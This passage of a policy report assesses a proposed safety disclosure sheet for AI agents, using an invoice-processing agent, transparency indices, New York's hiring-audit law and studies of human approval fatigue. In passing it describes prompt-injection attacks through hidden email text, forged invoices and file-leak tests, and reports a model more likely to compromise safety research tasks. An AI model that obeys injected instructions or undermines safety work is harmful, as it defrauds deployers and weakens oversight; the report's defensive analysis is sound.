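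The results table draws most on *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It requires the number of test items, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It rates how clearly a company reports a test, not how good the test was, and the disclosure sheet has the same limitation.

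The profile from Hsu and colleagues most closely resembles the sheet. Besides the sources and expiry rules, it has three levels of assurance: the deploying institution describes the agent, tests it, or has a qualified outsider test it. But the institution writes the profile, and its scope excludes judging whether cybersecurity is adequate. The sheet focuses on the vendor's attack results and also covers the manipulation of customers.

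*Policy Cards* (2025) criticises documents of this kind for describing a system without constraining how people run it, and that criticism applies to the sheet. The software-enforced settings it lists do limit the agent, and a factual statement in it could become a warranty if the contract includes that statement, but the firm still has to choose the settings and negotiate the contract.

### Objections to disclosing

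**Help to attackers.** Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat compare disclosure with publishing open-source code. They argue that outside scrutiny of open-source code led to faster fixes and safer software, although critics had predicted that publishing it would help attackers. They would publish a system's design, test methods and general hazards but restrict exact attack prompts and filter thresholds.

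The comparison is weaker for agents, because a programmer can usually fix a flaw in code, but nobody can fully remove prompt injection, so an attacker might use a published weakness for months. Still, a fraudster would learn little from the public rates. Anyone who wants to defraud an accounts department will try email anyway, because trying takes almost no effort. A description of the scenarios in which the agent failed is much more useful to an attacker, so it should stay out of the public version.

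**Trade secrets.** Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they would not want to disclose their prompts, internal rules and methods of adapting models. They also feared that competitors would use public-records requests to obtain anything they wrote. The sheet requires a vendor to disclose any instruction to favour a product or discourage refunds, because customers bear the consequences. It doesn't require the vendor's full instructions, its training data or an account of how its filters work. Disclosing a failure rate may embarrass a vendor, but competitors could not learn from it how to build the agent.

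Other vendors in the study could not answer because the model's developer had not told them. An answer of "unknown" lets them admit this and shows the buyer which company to ask.

**Cost to small vendors.** Eight of the twelve fields need mainly records that a competent vendor should already keep. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose generating much of a card automatically each time the company builds a new version, which suits the component file well. The four test fields cost more. At an invented price of ten cents a run, the example's 5,000 invoice runs and 3,600 attacks on bank details would cost $860, but designing realistic scenarios and checking the outcomes could take weeks of skilled work.

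A small vendor can begin by testing its most dangerous surface and mark the rest "not tested". This will make it look worse than a large rival with a full table, but hiding the gap would pass the risk to buyers who don't know about it. Vendors could also share the cost of testing common scenarios, such as forged invoices, through a trade body.

**False precision.** A rate of 10% looks exact even when it comes from six failures in 60 scenarios. Printing the counts and the range helps, but the rate in the firm's mailbox may fall outside that range because the mailbox differs from the vendor's scenarios. The attack results are more reliable for choosing between two settings tested on the same scenarios than for forecasting losses, so the first-page warnings include a comparison wherever the vendor has one.

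**Numbers that vendors learn to game.** A vendor can tune its agent to pass its own tests, drop the scenarios it fails or quietly make them easier. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and they cite evidence that AI companies have tried several variants of a model to score well on particular benchmarks. Three rules would make this harder:

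- The vendor keeps every row from the previous sheet, and explains any test it has changed or dropped.
- An outside tester holds back some scenarios and replaces them regularly.
- A serious failure goes on the first page however good the average is. Hsu and colleagues go further and refuse to issue a profile if the agent fails a critical safety condition.

A vendor that controls its own testing can still cheat, and the outside laboratory in the example covered only three of the 12 rows with results. The firm should therefore test the agent with its own forged invoices before giving it access to real money.

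### Public and confidential details

Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that developers use internally, recommend high-level summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators or for third parties under confidentiality agreements. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give an independent body any details too dangerous to print, and publish that body's statement about them. The disclosure sheet combines the two approaches:

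| Who may see it | Details |
|---|---|
| The public | The first page, the results table, the edition's safeguards, the general categories of hidden limits, the number and type of incidents, the outside testers' names |
| Deployers and serious buyers, under confidentiality | The full component file, what the weak scenarios had in common, incident details without customers' names, weaknesses that the vendor has not yet fixed |
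| Outside testers and regulators | The exact text of successful attacks, filter thresholds, the scenarios held back from the vendor |

The results table is public so that buyers can compare products before signing anything with either vendor. Buyers also need the confidential details before they pay, because they must first decide whether to buy the agent at all. Only the testers keep the working attacks, since a fraudster could pose as a buyer. The testers state on the sheet whether that material supports the published figures.

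The confidentiality agreement must not prevent the firm from acting on what it learns. The firm has to be free to warn its clerks and customers, inform its insurer and regulator, and publish the results of its own tests.

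## How reliably vendors would disclose

Companies that sell AI agents publish a good deal about what the agents can do but little about how they fail. Most vendors would probably complete the descriptive parts of the disclosure sheet and leave gaps in the test results. The evidence comes from surveys of what AI companies publish and from a New York City law that has required similar disclosures about hiring software since 2023.

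### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates for the AI Agent Index and kept 30. Each agent had to work with little supervision, handle general tasks and run without programming. It also had to be popular or come from a major company. Seven researchers filled in the 45 fields for each agent, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Fewer than a quarter replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

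The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%). The safety entries covered eight subjects for each agent, including safeguards, internal safety tests, outside testing and known incidents. On everything else, such as prices, features and underlying models, only 92 of 1,110 entries (8%) were empty. Enterprise agents, the group closest to the invoice agent, had two-thirds of their safety entries empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

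Only four of the 30 agents in the Index had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models rather than build on another company's. The Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

Vendors were much more willing to document compliance with general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects data. Only five agents had no such standard documented. Corporate buyers often ask for these certificates, which probably explains much of the difference. But an agent can still follow instructions hidden in an invoice even if its vendor holds every certificate. HubSpot, for example, documents several compliance standards for its Breeze agents and names the company that tested them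 by trying to break in, but doesn't give the test's method or results.

An entry in the Index is filled if the researchers found any public information, however thin, and empty if they found none. A vendor with an empty entry may still have shown its results to customers in confidence. The Index leaves out agents built for a single field, which could include an invoice agent. It also favours large companies, and small vendors may well publish less. The counts are approximate. The University of Cambridge announced 198 empty entries in total, while the paper gives 227.

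The Index cannot show a trend, because only nine of its fields are unchanged from the 2024 edition, according to its website. Its data end on 31 December 2025. The clearest improvement after that date is the attack and workplace tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. Both companies were already among the most open, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with information on all eight safety subjects. But many other vendors left performance results out of the fact sheets they completed for American local governments.

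### Three years of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The developers of the underlying models have a longer record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025.

The rise and the fall both partly reflect changes in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to file reports instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers added four companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made the criteria for several indicators stricter. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies.

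But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, and Amazon's by two. A vendor that completes the sheet one year may therefore leave parts of it blank the next.

The 2024 result is the most useful one for a deployer because it suggests that companies hold information they will release when asked in a standard form. Having business customers also encourages disclosure. The three highest scorers in 2025, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to businesses. This seems to conflict with the AI Agent Index, in which enterprise agents had the most missing safety information, but the two surveys measure different things. Wan and colleagues base much of their score on training data, computing and usage policies. Staufer and colleagues looked for safety evidence about finished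 agents, many of which run on rented models.

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all five scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies, which are the easiest parts of the disclosure sheet to complete.

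### The quality of what companies publish

Developers run and report many tests, but Wan and colleagues found that the reports often lacked the detail outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a buyer cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

A company can also publish an accurate result where few readers will notice it. In July 2026, a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticised Anthropic for doing this. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula said the model had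 also become worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm, and that Anthropic reported these declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

Simula could make the criticism only because Anthropic had published the unfavourable results, including those from a government tester. Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons between models and about test questions that had leaked into training data, though it disclosed less about leaked questions than in its earlier cards. It found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. The decline in resistance to prompt injection may depend on which models are compared, since Mythos 5 did better than the older Opus 4.8 on the shared Gray Swan benchmark. The criticism of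 emphasis still seems fair. A vendor's disclosure sheet could avoid the same fault by printing the previous version's result beside each new one.

At the other end of the market, many developers copy their warnings. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections in model cards on Hugging Face were exact duplicates of others. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. Hobbyists write many of these cards, so the figures are weak evidence about companies with paying customers.

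### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the closest thing to a test of mandatory disclosure about AI products. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary on its website and notify applicants. The summary reports impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

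For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports by November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software.

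These figures are not compliance rates, because outsiders cannot tell whether the law applies to a given employer. Some employers use no such tool, and others use one without knowing about the law. Others may still be waiting for an auditor, may have emailed their notice, or may have posted the audit where applicants cannot find it.

**Employers decide whether the law covers them.** The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service reported other employers doing the same.

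**Posting a bad result can be riskier for an employer than posting nothing.** Publishing a ratio of 0.6 complies with the city's law, but an applicant's lawyer could then use it as evidence of discrimination. The maximum penalty for not posting is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer estimated its chance of paying that at one in 50 (an invented figure), the expected cost of not posting would be about $11,000. A discrimination suit can cost far more. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

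The published results fit this explanation, though not perfectly. In the 2023 search, only nine of 386 ratios fell below 0.8, while auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below it. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits in their larger collection, so a fair number of employers evidently did publish unflattering figures. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios.

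Many of the audits that employers did post were poor evidence. Of those that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants, and 86% omitted the legally required date when the employer first used the tool. One audit tested the software on scores from a random-number function. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, and some employers replaced the old report at the same web address, which erased the record.

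The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years. Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who did not know about the software could not complain about it.

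That may now change. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff and an early focus on automated decisions. The counts of posted audits all predate these developments.

A disclosure sheet for agents would avoid part of the problem. A firm that bought an agent would notice if no sheet arrived, whereas a job applicant has no way to notice a missing audit. The company making the disclosure would also control the product, but New York places the duty on employers, who mostly rent their software and cannot see how it works. Weak tests and the fear of lawsuits would still be problems.

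### Forces for and against disclosure

**Large buyers** are probably the strongest force for reliable disclosure. They can refuse to sign, and they can test the agent themselves, which makes a false figure risky for the vendor. Once the vendor has written a disclosure sheet for a bank, it can give the same sheet to a firm with 40 employees at almost no extra cost. A few demanding customers could therefore improve disclosure for everyone, unless their contracts keep the results confidential. But large buyers ask about their own losses, so a bank will want to know how often outsiders fool the agent and may not ask whether the agent talks customers out of refunds.

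**Insurers** have a similar interest, since those that cover payment fraud pay when an attack works. They could charge more to cover an agent whose vendor answers "not tested". But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and agents change too quickly to build up much of a claims history, so insurers' influence is still speculative.

**Liability** can both encourage and discourage disclosure. A vendor can lose a case because it stayed silent about a danger it could have known about, or because a record shows that it knew. False statements are riskier still, so lawyers are likely to make the disclosure sheet more accurate but shorter. Legislators could ease this conflict by limiting how plaintiffs may use an honest disclosure. When *Null Compliance* was published, no federal body had offered employers such protection for their New York audits.

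Regulators can reach vendors that no large buyer deals with. New York's experience suggests that effective regulation needs staff who look for violations without waiting for complaints, a public register of disclosure documents, and a clear rule about which products are covered. Colorado's law has less than half of a full-time position for enforcement, so it lacks at least the staff.

**Outside auditors** are about to gain a larger role. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, but there is no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's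 AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The accord could improve what developers tell vendors, particularly if the auditors publish their findings. But it does not apply to the independent vendors that build agents on these companies' models, and an audit of a model does not cover the invoice agent. Each company will also choose its own auditor, as New York's employers do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as telling them to police themselves. The White House has considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

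Even willing vendors would lack a common test for most of the fields, and developers' own figures for prompt injection can rank the same models in opposite orders. Putting a formula in the rules is not enough to ensure consistent figures either. New York City defines the impact ratio so that it cannot exceed one, yet 54% of the audits contained a higher figure because auditors had interpreted the definition differently.

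The other obstacle is competition from vendors that don't disclose. Anthropic's detailed attack rates, for example, brought it bad publicity that less open competitors avoided. A vendor that reports that its invoice agent accepted 14 of 100 forged invoices will lose some sales to one that reports nothing, unless buyers treat missing figures as a bad sign. Requiring every vendor to disclose removes this disadvantage, which is the best argument for a law over voluntary disclosure.

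### Ratings by field and regime

The ratings below are judgements based on this record, not measurements. "Likely" means at least two in three vendors would give an accurate and current answer, "partly likely" means between one and two in three would, and "unlikely" means fewer than one in three would. An honest "not tested" does not count as an answer.

Under the voluntary regime, nobody requires the sheet. Under the contractual regime, a large buyer makes it a condition of sale and can test the agent. The legal regime assumes a statute that covers every vendor and makes developers supply the facts vendors need, and an agency with enough staff to check some of the sheets. The legal column is the least certain because New York had no such agency.

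| Fields on the sheet | Voluntary | Contractual | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and deployer controls (1, 9) | **Partly likely.** Vendors list uses readily but keep the controls vague. | **Likely.** The buyer can insist on named settings. | **Likely.** Precise limits on use also protect the vendor in court. |
| Version, components and expiry (2, 12) | **Unlikely.** Agents change often, and few customers ask for a list. | **Partly likely.** Software can generate the list, but developers may not report every model change. | **Partly likely.** Vendors would produce lists, many of them incomplete, as with ordinary software. |
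| Reliability (3) | **Partly likely.** Good results help sales, but vendors choose the test. | **Likely.** The buyer can repeat the test on its own invoices. | **Partly likely.** Without a common test, vendors can pick easy invoices. |
| Unprompted harm and resistance to outsiders (4, 5) | **Unlikely.** Most vendors publish no safety results, and silent rivals gain. | **Partly likely.** Large buyers can demand results, but few can judge an attack test. | **Partly likely.** Vendors would run tests but could choose weak attackers. |
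| Manipulation of people (6) | **Unlikely.** The results are embarrassing, and no standard test exists. | **Unlikely.** The buyer may profit from the behaviour and not ask. | **Partly likely.** A law could require simple checks, such as comparing answers with the refund policy. |
| Safeguards and hidden limits (7, 8) | **Partly likely.** Vendors advertise safeguards but seldom mention fallback models. | **Partly likely.** The vendor knows its own safeguards but perhaps not the developer's limits. | **Likely.** The vendor can answer from its settings and the developer's documents. |
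| Incidents (10) | **Unlikely.** An admission can cost sales and invite lawsuits. | **Partly likely.** The vendor will report incidents at this buyer more readily than those at others. | **Partly likely.** The fear of lawsuits remains, and an agency cannot easily find hidden incidents. |
| Outside testing (11) | **Unlikely.** Few vendors publish any, and some name a tester without giving results. | **Likely.** The buyer can ask the tester directly. | **Likely.** An agency can easily check who tested what, and when. |

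## How reliably deployers would act on a disclosure

Even a complete and accurate disclosure sheet protects nobody until the deployer changes a setting or a working habit. Studies of software buyers and of people who supervise agents suggest that many deployers would make a one-time change, but far fewer would keep up a daily check. Doctors responded to drug warnings in much the same way.

### Seven steps from the sheet to the settings

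| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the tests to the firm's own surface and version | The firm relies on a figure for another surface or an older version | The version on the sheet differs from the one on the administrator's screen |
| 2. List the blanks | The reader takes a missing result for a good one | The purchase file names no untested risk |
| 3. Ask the vendor in writing | The vendor answers late, vaguely or only by phone | The agent goes live with no reply on file |
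| 4. Run a test | Staff try only ordinary invoices | The test record contains no attacks |
| 5. Set permissions and approvals | Someone grants wide access to get started and never narrows it | The agent has permissions it has not used for a month |
| 6. Warn staff and customers | The sheet stays with the administrator | A clerk cannot say which payments need a phone call |
| 7. Recheck after each change notice | Notices go to a mailbox that nobody reads | The running version is newer than the last one the firm checked |

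A manager with no technical training could look for any of these signs.

### From a sales figure to written questions

Suppose the invoice agent now runs on a later model than Claude Opus 4.8, and its salesperson says that attacks succeed only 2.09% of the time. VentureBeat (2026) gives that figure for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment with safeguards on. The firm's agent reads email and writes no code, so neither the surface nor the model version matches. The 0.5% figure for a browser would not help either, because Anthropic measured it in its own products, and VentureBeat warns that companies calling the model through the API do not get the same safeguards. It advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested.

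The firm therefore lists what it does not know: how often hidden text in an email manipulates the agent, how often the agent accepts a plain forgery, and whether an email could make the agent send out the firm's files. It asks the vendor in writing which results apply to its own edition. The vendor replies with the sheet for version 4.2. The results on the sheet, invented for this example, answer the first two questions but not the third, which stays on the firm's list.

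Many buyers would not get as far as acting on a disclosure. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of the business and security leaders surveyed said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), and only 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI had any practices for managing its security risks.

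The questions differ, and the British figure includes firms that had not yet bought anything, but the gap is probably due mainly to who answered. More than half of the British businesses had fewer than ten staff, while the Forum counts employers with up to 1,000 staff as small. BCG (2026) surveyed security chiefs and found that even most of their organisations had adopted minimal AI-specific controls, though only 70 people answered that question.

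Buyers who do ask often wait a long time. The Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026) reports on 1,465 IT and security staff in the United States, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific who help assess suppliers. On average, 27% of their suppliers never answered questionnaires, and 60% of respondents said an answer took four months or more. The proposed disclosure sheet expires after 90 days, so an answer that takes four months could describe an agent the vendor no longer sells. The survey accompanies a product of ProcessUnity, which sells software for assessing suppliers and benefits if the task looks hard. But the respondents' organisations had 2,643 suppliers on average, so a small firm with less bargaining power may well wait longer.

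A worrying answer does not always lead to action. In RiskRecon's *State of 3rd Party Risk 2020*, an older survey of staff who manage supplier risk, only 34% believed what vendors wrote in questionnaires, yet 81% said they rarely required vendors to fix the problems they found.

### The firm's own test

The firm can test for itself whether the agent leaks files. It connects a copy of the agent to a spare mailbox and a folder containing a fake payroll file, with the payment system disconnected. It then sends the agent 20 emails with hidden instructions to attach the file to a reply, and 30 forged invoices modelled on those from the firm's real suppliers. Before starting, the firm decides to keep the agent out of the real folder if it leaks the file even once.

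Suppose the agent leaks the file twice and proposes paying 5 of the 30 forgeries. The true rate for forgeries could then plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%, which is consistent with the 14% on the vendor's sheet. A test this small can reveal a serious weakness, but a clean result doesn't rule one out. If the agent had leaked nothing in 20 attempts, its true leak rate could still have been about 14%.

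Firms seem to prefer paperwork to practical tests. In the World Economic Forum survey, 66% of organisations evaluated their suppliers' security, but only 27% simulated incidents or practised recovering from them.

### A payment limit, an approval rule and a refusal

The firm makes three decisions:

- **Payment limit.** The payment system releases no more than $5,000 on a clerk's approval alone. For anything larger, a manager phones the supplier on a number already in the firm's files.
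- **Approval rule.** A clerk matches every proposal to a purchase order. Any change of bank details or new commitment, such as renewing a subscription, goes to the manager whatever the amount.
- **Refusal.** The firm does not connect the shared folder that holds its payroll files.

The refusal follows from the firm's own test and from the advice, which the Frontier Model Forum mentions, not to combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent. The agent also doesn't need payroll files to match invoices. Requiring approval for outgoing email would be a weaker remedy because, as OpenAI points out, it doesn't undo the agent's access to sensitive records it has already read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

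The value of the limit depends on how many forgeries the clerks miss. For illustration, suppose that 20 forged invoices for $50,000 each reach the agent in a year. At the sheet's rate of 14 in 100, it proposes paying 2.8 of them. If the clerks catch half, the expected loss is

2.8 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $70,000 a year.

Now suppose the manager's phone call exposes every forgery above the limit, but fraudsters learn about the limit and ask for just under $5,000. The expected loss is then

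2.8 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $7,000 a year,

and the limit saves $63,000.

| Forged proposals that clerks catch (illustrative) | Yearly loss without the limit | Yearly loss with the limit | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $14,000 | $1,400 | $12,600 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $7,000 | $63,000 |
| 5% | $133,000 | $13,300 | $119,700 |

The limit helps most when the clerks are least careful, and the firm does not have to predict how careful they will be. But a fraudster could send ten smaller invoices instead of one large one, so the firm should also cap the monthly total for each supplier. The calls would also take a manager 50 hours a year, assuming 300 large invoices at ten minutes each.

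Access that starts too broad tends to stay too broad. According to Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Is Really Telling CISOs* (2026), a security vendor's summary of an annual data breach report, suppliers took a median of nearly eight months to correct weak passwords and badly set permissions. Starting with narrow permissions and widening them on request is safer than planning to tighten them later.

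### Telling people and keeping up with changes

The administrator then has to tell the clerks and the customer-service team. In the UK government survey, only 19% of businesses had given staff any cyber security training or awareness session in the past year, ranging from 14% of micro businesses to 84% of large ones. But 58% had an agreed process for staff to follow with fraudulent emails or websites. The firm could add its rule on bank details to that process, which clerks already know, instead of circulating the sheet. It need only tell customers, in a line in the chat window, that staff answer safety questions.

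How firms treat known software flaws is the best available guide to how they would treat change notices. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) reports that Verizon, a telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government listed as already exploited by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. If a vendor changes its agent every 18 days, as in the earlier example, a firm that takes 43 days to react will be two versions behind.

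Switching off a permission takes a minute, while installing a software fix can mean testing and downtime, so firms might act on change notices faster than they install fixes. But the organisations in Verizon's data had an unusually strong reason to act and still left most of the work unfinished. The typical number of listed flaws each had to fix had grown from 11 to 16, which is another argument for sending few notices.

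Some firms never reassess their AI tools after buying them. In the World Economic Forum survey, 40% of organisations reviewed their AI tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. A firm that ignores a vendor's notice gives the vendor a defence if an injured customer later sues.

### Why supervision decays

Under the approval rule, the clerks have to check about 80 proposals a day, or 20,000 a year. If 2.8 of those 20,000 are forgeries, a forgery turns up about once in 7,000 proposals, or once every four months, so clerks who approve without looking will be right nearly every time.

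*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of supervision in a laboratory. 36 people who knew Python used a coding agent that sometimes returned plausible but faulty work that passed an automatic check. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

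A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If clerks behave similarly, they will be attentive for a short time after their firm loses money to a forged invoice, and the firm should use that time to change its settings.

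Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a decline in refusals over a longer session. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The firm's clerks would pass 50 requests on their first day. Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most requests with automated review, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, but the result is in line with the independent study.

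Habit is only part of the explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve requests because of fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Uninformative requests also contribute. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

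In the laboratory study, the share of hidden faults that participants caught rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the gain. The firm could give its clerks similar feedback by planting a forged invoice every week and telling them whether they caught it. Participants with more programming skill also did better, while those with more experience using agents did not, so the firm should probably choose a clerk who knows its suppliers over one who knows the software.

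However, checking 80 proposals carefully, at five minutes each, would take nearly seven hours. The firm has time to check only a minority of payments this carefully, so it needs the payment limit as well as the approval rule.

### Instructions, defaults and enforced limits

A written instruction such as "check every proposal" works only if somebody remembers to follow it each time. A safe default stays in effect until somebody changes it, and an enforced limit stays in effect even if nobody remembers the reason for it.

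*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of controlling an agent. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

| How participants controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked |
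|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 60% |
| Decided only on actions that an automated reviewer had flagged | 54% |
| Set their own standing rules in advance | 40% |

The standing rules did worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. No real money or messages were at stake, and Yan assigned some late recruits to the standing rules without randomising. But a firm that sets its agent to "ask" about everything is probably postponing its decisions until its staff are least likely to think about them.

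The automated reviewer in this experiment flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. The accurate warnings did little good because people clicking through requests still made the final decision. In Anthropic's study, the reviewer itself blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that this is better than constant approval, but points out that 11% still got through and would like more independent confirmation.

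People override defaults that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Deployers are probably more likely to keep a default that turns "Edit supplier records" off, because it interrupts people only when a supplier changes banks.

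Vendors can also change a default. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, but organisations whose administrators had fixed a setting kept it. A deployer should therefore fix the settings it depends on, even if the current default suits it.

The strongest limits don't rely on ordinary users to remember anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code runs unattended with no permission mode set, it denies any action that needs approval unless the deployer has set up a rule or program to approve it. Similarly, an invoice vendor could prevent an agent from paying a new account until a manager has recorded a phone call. Such limits sometimes block legitimate work, and the vendor cannot know what amount is routine for a particular firm, so it should build the limit and let the firm set the amount.

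### Which instructions deployers would follow

These ratings are judgements and use the same scale as the vendor ratings. A deployer counts as following an instruction only if it continues to do so.

| Instruction | Effort | Would anyone notice if the firm skipped it? | Who bears the loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave "Edit supplier records" off, where off is the default | None | Yes, the setting is on record | The firm | **Likely** |
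| Set a payment limit | About an hour, once | Yes, the setting is on record | The firm | **Likely** |
| Refuse a data source | None at first, some inconvenience later | Only if someone reviews the connections | The firm and the people in the files | **Partly likely** |
| Phone the supplier when bank details change | Ten minutes, now and then | Only if the software requires a record | The firm | **Partly likely** |
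| Turn on "Send safety questions to staff" | One click, then extra work for staff | Yes, the vendor can see the setting | Mostly customers | **Partly likely** |
| Match every proposal to a purchase order | Minutes, 80 times a day | Rarely, until a loss | The firm, seldom the clerk | **Unlikely** |
| Run an attack test before going live | A few days | No | The firm | **Unlikely** |
| Recheck after every change notice | Hours, several times a year | No | The firm | **Unlikely** |
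| Remove an instruction to limit refunds | One line, and the savings it brings | No | Customers | **Unlikely** |

Most of the ratings reflect how much effort a deployer would need to act on the disclosure, but the refund instruction is an exception. Removing it takes a minute, yet few firms would do so because they keep the money at the customer's expense. Clearer wording in the disclosure will not change that, so protecting those customers depends on consumer law or on a vendor that refuses to run such instructions.

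A vendor can raise some of the other ratings through its product. For example, the software can hold a payment after a change of bank details until someone enters the time of the phone call and the name of the person who answered. This makes a skipped call visible. A clerk could still invent the entry, but that is much more serious than forgetting to call.

### Firms with no security staff

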